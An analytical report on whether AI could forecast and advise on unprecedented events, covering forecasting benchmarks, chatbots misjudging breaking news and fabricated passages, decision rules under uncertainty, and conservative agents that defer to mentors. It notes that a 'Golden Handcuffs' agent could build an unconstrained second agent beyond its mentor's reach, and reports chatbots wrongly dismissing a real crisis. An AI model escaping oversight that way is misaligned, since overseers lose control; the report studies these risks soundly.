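The definition of superintelligence used so far only compares an AI with people, so it doesn't establish the third step of the argument, that a superintelligence would have to handle situations with no precedent. People have no precedent for a war between Mexico and Canada either, so the AI would only have to judge such a war slightly better than they do. It could even judge it worse, since the definition covers "almost" every mental task, which allows exceptions.

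### A stricter definition

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, sets a much higher standard. In a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes superintelligence as a system that is flawless at picking out the key features of data and at making predictions "where predictions are possible". He deliberately chose a definition that no human meets. He regards science as a kind of compression. For example, a few short laws replaced the long tables of planetary positions that astronomers had recorded for centuries, and predicted where the planets would go next.

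Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, a paper on which Zenil is the senior author, turned this idea into a test. They gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A wrong formula earns nothing. A correct formula that captures a rule earns up to 1 point, a list of the positions of the 1s earns up to a tenth of a point, and an answer that only repeats the sequence earns up to a hundredth. The score is

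φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers of each correct type, and each δ measures, from 0 to 1, how simple those answers are compared with the sequences. All of GPT-4.5's answers were lists of positions, with a δ of 0.419, so it scored 0.042. This was the best result of any language model. Claude 3.5 found a real rule for 6% of the sequences but got 80% of them wrong, and it scored 0.033. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got every sequence wrong and scored zero.

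Only the researchers' own method got a perfect score, and it does so by design, so its score is a reference point rather than the result of a fair comparison. The method runs a very large number of small programs and records how often they produce each short sequence, which makes it a rough, practical relative of Solomonoff induction.

The models' low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 could have scored nearly 0.01 by copying each sequence, so it probably attempted real formulas and failed. But many short sequences have no description much simpler than themselves, which leaves little for a model to discover. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, since such sequences are common in training data. Zenil told Nautilus that the systems now proving old mathematical conjectures combine language models with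 tools that follow logical rules. If so, the results bear more on how to build a superintelligence than on whether one is possible.

The condition "where predictions are possible" matters most for step 3. In another experiment, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues asked three specialised programs to predict the last digit of a binary sequence. When the sequence had a hidden rule, the best program was right 70% of the time. When it was random, all three were right about half the time, and greater intelligence would not have helped. So by Zenil's definition, a superintelligence doesn't have to predict the parts of an unprecedented war that are matters of chance.

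The strict definition, however, requires a machine to find every pattern that exists, and Putnam's 1963 argument rules that out for any method a computer can run. Taken literally, the definition describes a machine nobody can build, so step 3 is impossible to satisfy. The loose definition makes step 3 almost trivial. It is more useful to ask which parts of a forecast greater intelligence would improve.

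### Thought, information and chance

Some uncertainty disappears with more thought. Suppose Mexican ships sink a Canadian frigate off Veracruz, and an analyst doesn't know whether the NATO treaty obliges Canada's allies to respond. The treaty covers attacks on members' ships only in certain waters, including the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Veracruz lies south of that line, so the allies have no obligation to respond, though they may choose to help. The analyst could have worked this out from the treaty and a map. A superintelligence should have very little uncertainty of this kind.

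Other uncertainty disappears only with more information. The analyst may not know whether the US government has privately promised to let Mexico's ships pass. Reasoning about American interests can suggest which answer is more likely, but to be sure the analyst would need information that a few officials already have.

Greater intelligence helps here when the missing fact is public but hard to find. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Preseen's system answered one question by reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and another by following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. But reading faster doesn't help when the missing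 fact was never written down, as with an unrecorded promise.

The remaining uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could eliminate it with the information available. Suppose Mexico plans to land troops near Halifax on a fixed day three months from now, and a storm would stop the landing. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Until about 15 days before the landing, a superintelligence could do little better than look up how often storms hit Halifax at that time of year, but a week before, it could do much better.

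An enemy can also create uncertainty on purpose. Suppose Mexico is attacking Canada, which has enough troops to defend Halifax or St John's but not both, and Canada's commander tosses a coin at the last moment to choose between them. Mexico's planners will guess right half the time, however intelligent they are. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a significant share of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had recognised the deception sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the German army. Weisiger thinks an AI might have found the best gamble available but could not have removed the risk.

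This argument works best when the two sides are evenly matched, since a far stronger army may win no matter where the enemy is waiting. It also assumes that the enemy is unpredictable. People who try to act randomly without a coin or a computer tend to fall into patterns that a superintelligence might detect.

### How close are people to the limit?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Their claim is easier to examine using the squared-error score introduced at the start of this report, which forecasters call the Brier score. The score is (q − o)², where q is the forecast and o is the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

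If the event's chance, given everything the forecaster could know, is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a storm on the day of the landing. A forecaster who says 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better. Better judgement can remove the second forecaster's extra 0.04 but not the remaining 0.21.

New information can also lower the 0.21. Suppose a weather report the day before sorts such days into two groups. A quarter of the days have a 90% chance of a storm and the rest have a 10% chance, so the overall chance is still 30%. A forecaster who reads the report can score 0.09 on average. How much of the uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what the forecaster can find out in time.

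In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, July 2026). They argue that chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast these events, and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit". In terms of the formula, their claim is that trained people have already made (q − p)² small. Chess, by contrast, has no dice or hidden cards, so computers had a great deal of room to improve on human play.

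Nobody can check directly whether human forecasters have reached the limit of accuracy, because the true probability of a single election result or war is unknown. But if an AI consistently beat the best human teams on the same questions, with access to the same information, those teams could not have been at the limit.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats the prediction as a test. If AI forecasters reach the level of the best humans and stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills, such as persuasion. If AI forecasters far surpass the best humans, people should expect AI to do the same in other skills. Alexander thought one year would give a good indication and two would settle the matter.

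Alexander was less sure about long-term changes, changes to a whole society and "truly weird events", because there is less evidence on how well forecasters handle them. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His allies were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad, because he had rejected the systems' advice the first time it seriously challenged his views. His doubt may be justified, but people could also call a question weird simply because they dislike the answer.

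### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or estimate how likely events are.

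In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgement about "novel, one-off events".

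The institute found that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The gap is therefore no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality either, because a small real difference could easily produce the same result. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

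The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the first group of superforecasters and the latest models had answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

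Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this human baseline because the superforecasters worked mostly alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their predictions. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment cites research showing that teams do better. It also disputes how novel the market questions are. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can largely answer from football statistics. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute's own caveats support the complaint about the baseline.

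The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published results by early December, so the human scores are still more than two years old.

### What copying the market earns

A system can also look like a good forecaster on market questions by staying close to what other people think, because the instructions usually include the market's price for the event, which is roughly the probability that traders give it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

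Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how many points copying would earn. ForecastBench converts its difficulty-adjusted Brier scores into a Brier Index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight gives 100. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
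| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did much better when they saw the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. The superforecasters also saw prices, and they improved on them. Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%. They lack the search tools and other software of the best systems, though, so the table understates what AI can do without a market.

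Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. None reliably beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. If the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse were all as good as the market, about two would look clearly better by luck, and two did. They were Cassi and the superforecasters. Because other people had singled them out before the analysis, Dominus thinks their results deserve more weight than two lucky entries out of 527 would.

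The 442 entries that Dominus describes as scoring below the price the forecasters saw were actually compared with the price on the day their forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate, so the test was a little too hard. The result is similar against the price they did see, as 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, also found that the leading models added almost no information to the price over 25 rounds, while superforecasters added much more.

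In a crisis between Mexico and Canada, an AI might have no useful market price to start from. Few people would have studied the question, and those who had would face the same lack of precedents. A good score on questions that have market prices is therefore weak evidence that the AI could produce a sound estimate by itself.

### Contests with people taking part

The forecasting website Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period, which avoids relying on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two results are too close to zero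 to show a real difference, although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. De Neufville had compared the results of earlier cups to those of exhibition matches, because the cups are not strict head-to-head tests.

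Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. These results don't refute that, because the prediction allows for AI catching up. An AI that had reached a permanent limit and one that was about to pass the best humans could both get scores like these. Still, the AI team closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, so it would be a striking coincidence if progress stopped exactly here.

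Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, concluded that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions but remains unproven on other kinds. One kind is conditional, such as how a certain party winning an election would change the likelihood of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them, though they expected it to improve gradually. Another conditional question is how a war between Mexico and Canada would go if one broke out.

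### Why a war nobody expects is different

Someone has to think of every question in a forecasting contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions that will have an objective answer by the end of 2027 and a source to settle it. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. The outbreak was a one-off event, but it had already begun and newspapers were covering it. Market questions can be easier still. Dominus found that half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which means traders considered them nearly settled.

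Forecasters may not think to ask about an unexpected war until it is about to begin. AI could help because it can consider far more possibilities than the organisers of a forecasting contest can. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can already write their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities. Such a system might write a question about Mexico and Canada without anyone suggesting it, but it would still be hard to tell whether its estimate was any good.

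The Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events, as the earlier forecasts of one in a hundred and one in a million showed. Suppose each of several hundred unusual wars has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster gives each one 0.1%. The error adds an average of only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, to the score for each war. An error of ten percentage points on one ordinary question adds an average of 0.01, about as much as the errors on 123 of the wars combined. A system could therefore rank first on a leaderboard while badly underestimating the chance of every rare disaster.

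The logarithmic loss used to train language models penalizes this mistake more heavily. If one of the wars happens, the loss is about 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%. But applying this larger penalty requires waiting for such a war, and the wars may not be independent. If all of them would follow from a breakdown of the United States, a thousand questions about them would provide little more evidence than one.

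In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* measured their accuracy on 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, but this is weak evidence about which group had better estimates for the catastrophes themselves.

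AI's rapid progress is a rare case in which forecasters have had several chances to learn from an unusual development. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. In November AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year.

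Some experts treat these misses as one large error, because the different abilities of AI tend to improve together. Others suspect the misses came from the forecasters' usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly for the present case. That method works well on most questions, while reasoning from big ideas usually does badly. AI may be an exception because its past was such a poor guide to its future. If so, a system trained to win ordinary forecasting contests could learn the wrong habits for an unprecedented war. But it would be just as risky for the system to prefer big ideas every time an event seemed new.

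The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to overcome the lack of repeated cases by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, trade and fight. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see how often an event follows. They can also change a single thing and measure its effect. They could, for example, set up thousands of first wars between two countries separated by a stronger one, and check whether an AI's probabilities match the results. This would test how well the AI reasons about rare and conditional events in a world with known rules, but not how well it reasons about causes of war that the game's designers left out.

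## Deciding when no earlier case applies

If Mexico and Canada went to war, governments would have to act before anyone knew whose forecast was right. An AI adviser would first have to accept that the war was happening. It would then have to recommend a course of action without reliable odds, or recognise that it should leave the choice to people.

### Recognising that something new has happened

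An AI can fail at the first step by rejecting evidence that an unprecedented event is happening. In *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, Lewis Liu, an AI scientist and investor, describes asking several chatbots in January 2026 about the crisis over American demands for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Liu showed them a screenshot of the Wikipedia page on the crisis, and every model called it a fabrication. When Liu cited news reports, ChatGPT 5.2, on its highest reasoning and research settings, still replied that the crisis was not real and told Liu to relax. Liu thinks the models had absorbed the norms of the Western alliance so thoroughly that they could not accept evidence that contradicted those norms.

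This is one user's account. Liu names only ChatGPT and does not publish the conversations, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. A screenshot is also easy to fake.

A similar failure earlier that month may have had a simpler cause. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, Wired's executive editor, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google's model got it right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Wired blamed old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the more likely explanation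 is that ChatGPT did not search the first time.

Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots rely on software to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and so had spent less computing power on it. If questions about astonishing events look fraudulent, a system may do too little checking on the questions that most need it.

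Searching would have fixed the Maduro answers but would not have helped Liu, who had already supplied the sources. Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that systems could make "silent and unpredictable" bad decisions when their inputs differed greatly from their training data. A chatbot that calls a real crisis a hoax fails silently because its answer sounds as confident as a correct one.

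### Rejecting true reports and believing false ones

*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a similar error in a model that judged videos by their content alone. The model labelled a real construction accident as fake because it rated the worker's injury as highly improbable. Another model could search for outside evidence but treated finding none as proof that nothing had happened. There may be very little evidence to find in the first hours of a new kind of event.

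Some models are more sceptical than others. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models genuine articles to judge without letting them search. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called celebrity news fake more often than hard news, by 8.8 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the celebrity stories in a sober style made little consistent difference, so the gap in the first two models was probably due to the type of story and not just its wording.

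A model that believes everything is no better. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested four models on single passages of news from after their training, asking whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in 100 were fabricated, the models would flag 98 fabricated articles and about 4,550 genuine ones out of every 10,000, so 98% of their warnings would be false alarms.

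When Zhang and Stadie asked for forecasts instead, the models showed almost none of this suspicion. A fabricated article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts it contradicted, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. The models' written explanations questioned the invented event only about 5% of the time. Yet when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They can evidently compare passages for signs of invention, but they don't unless asked.

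Telling a model to check its sources does not reliably stop it from accepting false answers. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave six models questions along with passages that supported either the true answer or a false one. One set of instructions let the models weigh the passage against their own knowledge. Another told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline to answer. On events after its training, Claude 3.7 accepted 71.6% of the false answers under the first instructions and 60.9% under the second. But its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. Claude had become more reluctant to answer, but little better at telling true from false. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted more false answers when told to check, 94.2% instead of 80.5%. These models are much older than the best of late 2026, but any model needs other information to check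 a passage about a new event.

Plausibility is a poor substitute for such a check. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models replaced correct knowledge with false retrieved content more than 60% of the time, though less often when the content was more unrealistic. Resisting unrealistic content protects a model from crude falsehoods, but it would also make the model less likely to accept a true report of a war between Mexico and Canada.

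*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes estimating how reliable retrieved material is instead of following a fixed rule about whether to trust it. The method helped considerably when documents were wrong and did little harm when they were right. But it works by combining a document with information the model already has, and the model has none about a new event.

Published tests of chatbots often measure whether they accept false stories but not whether they reject true ones. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got false answers from several models about fake content circulating online, even after publishing articles on the subject. A chatbot that called every surprising story false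 would pass both tests. A fairer test would mix false stories with true ones that are just as surprising.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how an AI could avoid both errors. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that Mexican and Canadian ships fired on each other today. A news site then reports that they did. Suppose the site would carry this report 90% of the time if it were true and 0.1% of the time if it were false. The probability becomes

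(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 8%

At 8%, the AI should neither announce a war nor tell its user to relax. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the probability to almost 99%. If the second report were only a copy of the first, the probability would stay at about 8%. The AI therefore needs to find out where each report came from, because that matters more here than how strange the story sounds.

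### Knight's uncertainty and Savage's small worlds

Even an AI that accepts the reports has no record of similar wars to help it predict what will happen next. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or take them from statistics, from uncertainty, where the case is too unlike others to do either. A fire insurer faces risk, because thousands of similar houses show how often houses burn. A government watching Mexico and Canada drift towards war faces uncertainty, since the reference classes considered earlier gave yearly chances of war that differed by a factor of about 800.

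The statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to treat both cases alike. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they gave every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a value, and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The probabilities can be inferred from the bets a person is willing to make, so they need not come from statistics.

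Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, challenged this in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Savage's defenders regard this as a mistake that people should correct. Others think it reasonable to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

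Meeting Savage's conditions also doesn't guarantee that a person's probabilities are accurate. One adviser could put the chance of a long war at 2% and another at 20%, and both could meet the conditions.

Savage limited the theory to what he called small worlds, in which a person can list every relevant state and the result of each option in each state. His example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Two states, a good egg or a rotten one, and these three options describe the problem well enough. Savage thought that people could not plan even a picnic this way if they had to consider everything that might happen. A superintelligence could consider far more states and options than a cook can, but somebody still has to decide which ones to leave out.

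### A decision about evacuation

Suppose Mexican and Canadian warships are facing each other after Canada seized a Mexican ship, and Canada's government asks an AI whether to bring Canadians home from Mexico. The AI considers three possibilities: a Mexican bluff, a brief clash, or a long war. The government can evacuate people now, wait, or prepare by chartering aircraft and telling people to pack. The table gives invented losses, which combine money, disruption and harm to people on a single scale.

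| Option | Bluff | Clash | Long war | Expected loss, odds of 90%, 8% and 2% | Expected loss, odds of 80%, 15% and 5% | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Prepare | 4 | 12 | 40 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 40 | 30 |

Expected loss is the average of an option's losses, weighted by the odds. With the first set of odds, waiting has an expected loss of 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 100, or 4.4, the lowest of the options. With the second set, preparing has the lowest expected loss, 7.0. The two sets are close enough that sensible advisers could disagree about which is right, and they couldn't settle it from records of past wars.

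The government could instead use a rule that doesn't require odds, such as choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. The government never loses more than 10 by evacuating, so this rule favours evacuation. Savage suggested comparing regret, the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same state. If the government waits and a long war follows, it loses 100 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 90. If it evacuates and Mexico was bluffing, its regret is 10. Evacuation therefore also has the smallest worst regret.

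Rules like these can be far too cautious because they leave out how likely each state is. A government that followed them would evacuate its citizens even if the chance of any fighting were one in a billion.

A compromise is to consider a range of plausible odds, find each option's highest expected loss within that range, and choose the option for which it is lowest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989. The rule doesn't require agreement on exact odds, but its result depends on which odds are considered plausible. If the range runs from the first set of odds in the table to the second, the highest expected losses are 10 for evacuating, 9.5 for waiting and 7.0 for preparing, so the government should prepare. If the range also includes odds of 60%, 25% and 15%, the highest expected loss for preparing rises to 11.4 and evacuating becomes the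 best option.

The AI can make that argument easier by working out the probabilities at which the recommendation changes. Suppose a clash is three times as likely as a long war. Then waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a long war is below about 3%, preparing does if it is between 3% and 10%, and evacuating does if it is higher. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 8% don't need to settle their dispute, because both figures lead to preparing.

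Sometimes the best choice is to gather more information. With the second set of odds, a government that knew in advance which state would occur could wait if it was a bluff and evacuate otherwise. Its expected loss would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, compared with 7.0 for preparing. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to 5 units, but nothing if it arrived after the airports had closed.

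### When the table leaves something out

The evacuation table covers only the possibilities the AI thought of. Suppose someone points out that criminal groups might use the crisis to attack crowded airports. If they did, the losses would be 150 for evacuating, 20 for waiting and 40 for preparing. The worst possible losses for the three options become 150, 100 and 40, so the rule that favoured evacuation now favours preparation. The worst regrets become 130, 90 and 30, which also favours preparation. The most cautious rules can therefore select the most dangerous option if the table omits the danger.

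In a 2013 paper, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how people should adjust their probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. The old possibilities become less likely but keep the same odds relative to each other. If the airport attacks are given a probability of 10%, the second set of odds changes from 80%, 15% and 5% to 72%, 13.5% and 4.5%, so a bluff is still 16 times as likely as a long war. The expected loss is then 24 for evacuating, about 10.6 for waiting and 10.3 for preparing.

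The rule provides no basis for giving the new possibility 10% rather than 1% or 40%. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also objected that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If criminal groups could shut Mexico's airports, Mexico's government might be less willing to send its forces to sea. A bluff would then be more likely relative to a long war, so keeping the old ratio would be a mistake.

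In later work, Karni and Vierø let people give some probability to "something I haven't thought of". This is sensible, but nobody can estimate the losses in a state they can't describe. An analyst can still ask which options would be easiest to change if something unexpected happened. For example, the government can charter aircraft and then leave them on the ground, but it can't easily undo an evacuation that has gone wrong.

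### Pessimistic agents

The most important choice for an AI that acts on its own may be whether to act. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids causing unprecedented events and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor could be a person or a program that people already trust.

The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the results of any series of actions, and gives each a weight that reflects how well it has predicted so far. It takes the models with the most weight until their combined weight reaches a fixed share β of the total, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan whose worst predicted result is best.

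Suppose an agent has two models of the dispute over the seized ship. The first, with 90% of the weight, predicts a reward of 0.9 for a blockade and 0.6 for talks. The second, with 10%, predicts that a blockade would start a war and earn a reward of 0, while talks would earn 0.5. An agent that maximised average reward would choose the blockade, which averages 0.81 against 0.59 for talks. When β is 95%, Cohen and Hutter's agent has to include both models. The lowest predicted reward is then 0 for the blockade and 0.5 for talks, so it chooses talks.

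At each step, the agent also estimates how well the mentor would do. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do better by more than a randomly varying margin, or if every plan has a worst result of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of a handover falls towards zero.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided a computer could recognise it without too much work. For every such event, the agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against this model more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the group, and any plan that causes E has a worst result of zero. If w is the model's starting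 weight, then

P(the agent never causes E before the mentor does) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%. The agent's designers only need a mentor who will not cause a disaster, so they don't have to list the disasters they fear or be able to define a bad event.

However, no practical computer could run the agent with a rich enough set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations would keep some of its safety. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to become as good as the mentor.

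### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler design with stronger guarantees in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could lower its rewards far more than raise them. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward drops to −1 or below.

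If L is 999, for example, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger a handover, because even with perfect rewards otherwise, the expected reward is 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn from it. The chance that such a period begins at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent uses a version of Solomonoff induction, so it considers every environment that a program could produce. If a short program can pick out the present moment as the first of its kind, the agent can't rule out that the rules are about to change. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to Knight's uncertainty. They proved that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E if

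L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required. "A Canadian warship fires on a Mexican one" might take a fairly short program for an agent with good data on ships. "Canada takes a step that makes war inevitable" would take a much longer one, and the agent might need an enormous L to avoid it.

A larger L also makes the agent ask for help more often. Ebtekar and Cohen proved an upper limit on the expected number of steps at which it hands over for safety:

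L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Here w is the agent's starting weight for the true model of the world, and γ sets how much it values future rewards. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−100), the upper limit is almost 7 million. That is a small share of a very long lifetime, but a war adviser that interrupted ministers so often would be useless. The true number could be much lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

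The design has other weaknesses, which Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. No computer can run it exactly. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it might never propose a kind of peace settlement that no mentor would have tried. It could also build a second agent without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the first might be unable to stop the second. The protection also weakens once an event has happened several times. If mentors repeatedly ordered warships to fire, the agent might eventually give such orders itself.

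### The human has no precedent either

An obvious objection to deferral is that the person who takes over, such as a Canadian defence minister, has no more experience of fighting Mexico than an AI has, and has read much less history.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee requires the mentor only to avoid causing a disaster, not to know the right answer. They point out that a human overseer may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, which is a problem for systems that rely on people to spot danger and step in. It is plausible that a mentor would avoid an elaborate scheme that nobody would carry out by accident, but less plausible that one would avoid war, which governments have often started through ordinary decisions. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions. For example, a minister who takes over when two fleets are already within range of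 each other may have no safe option left.

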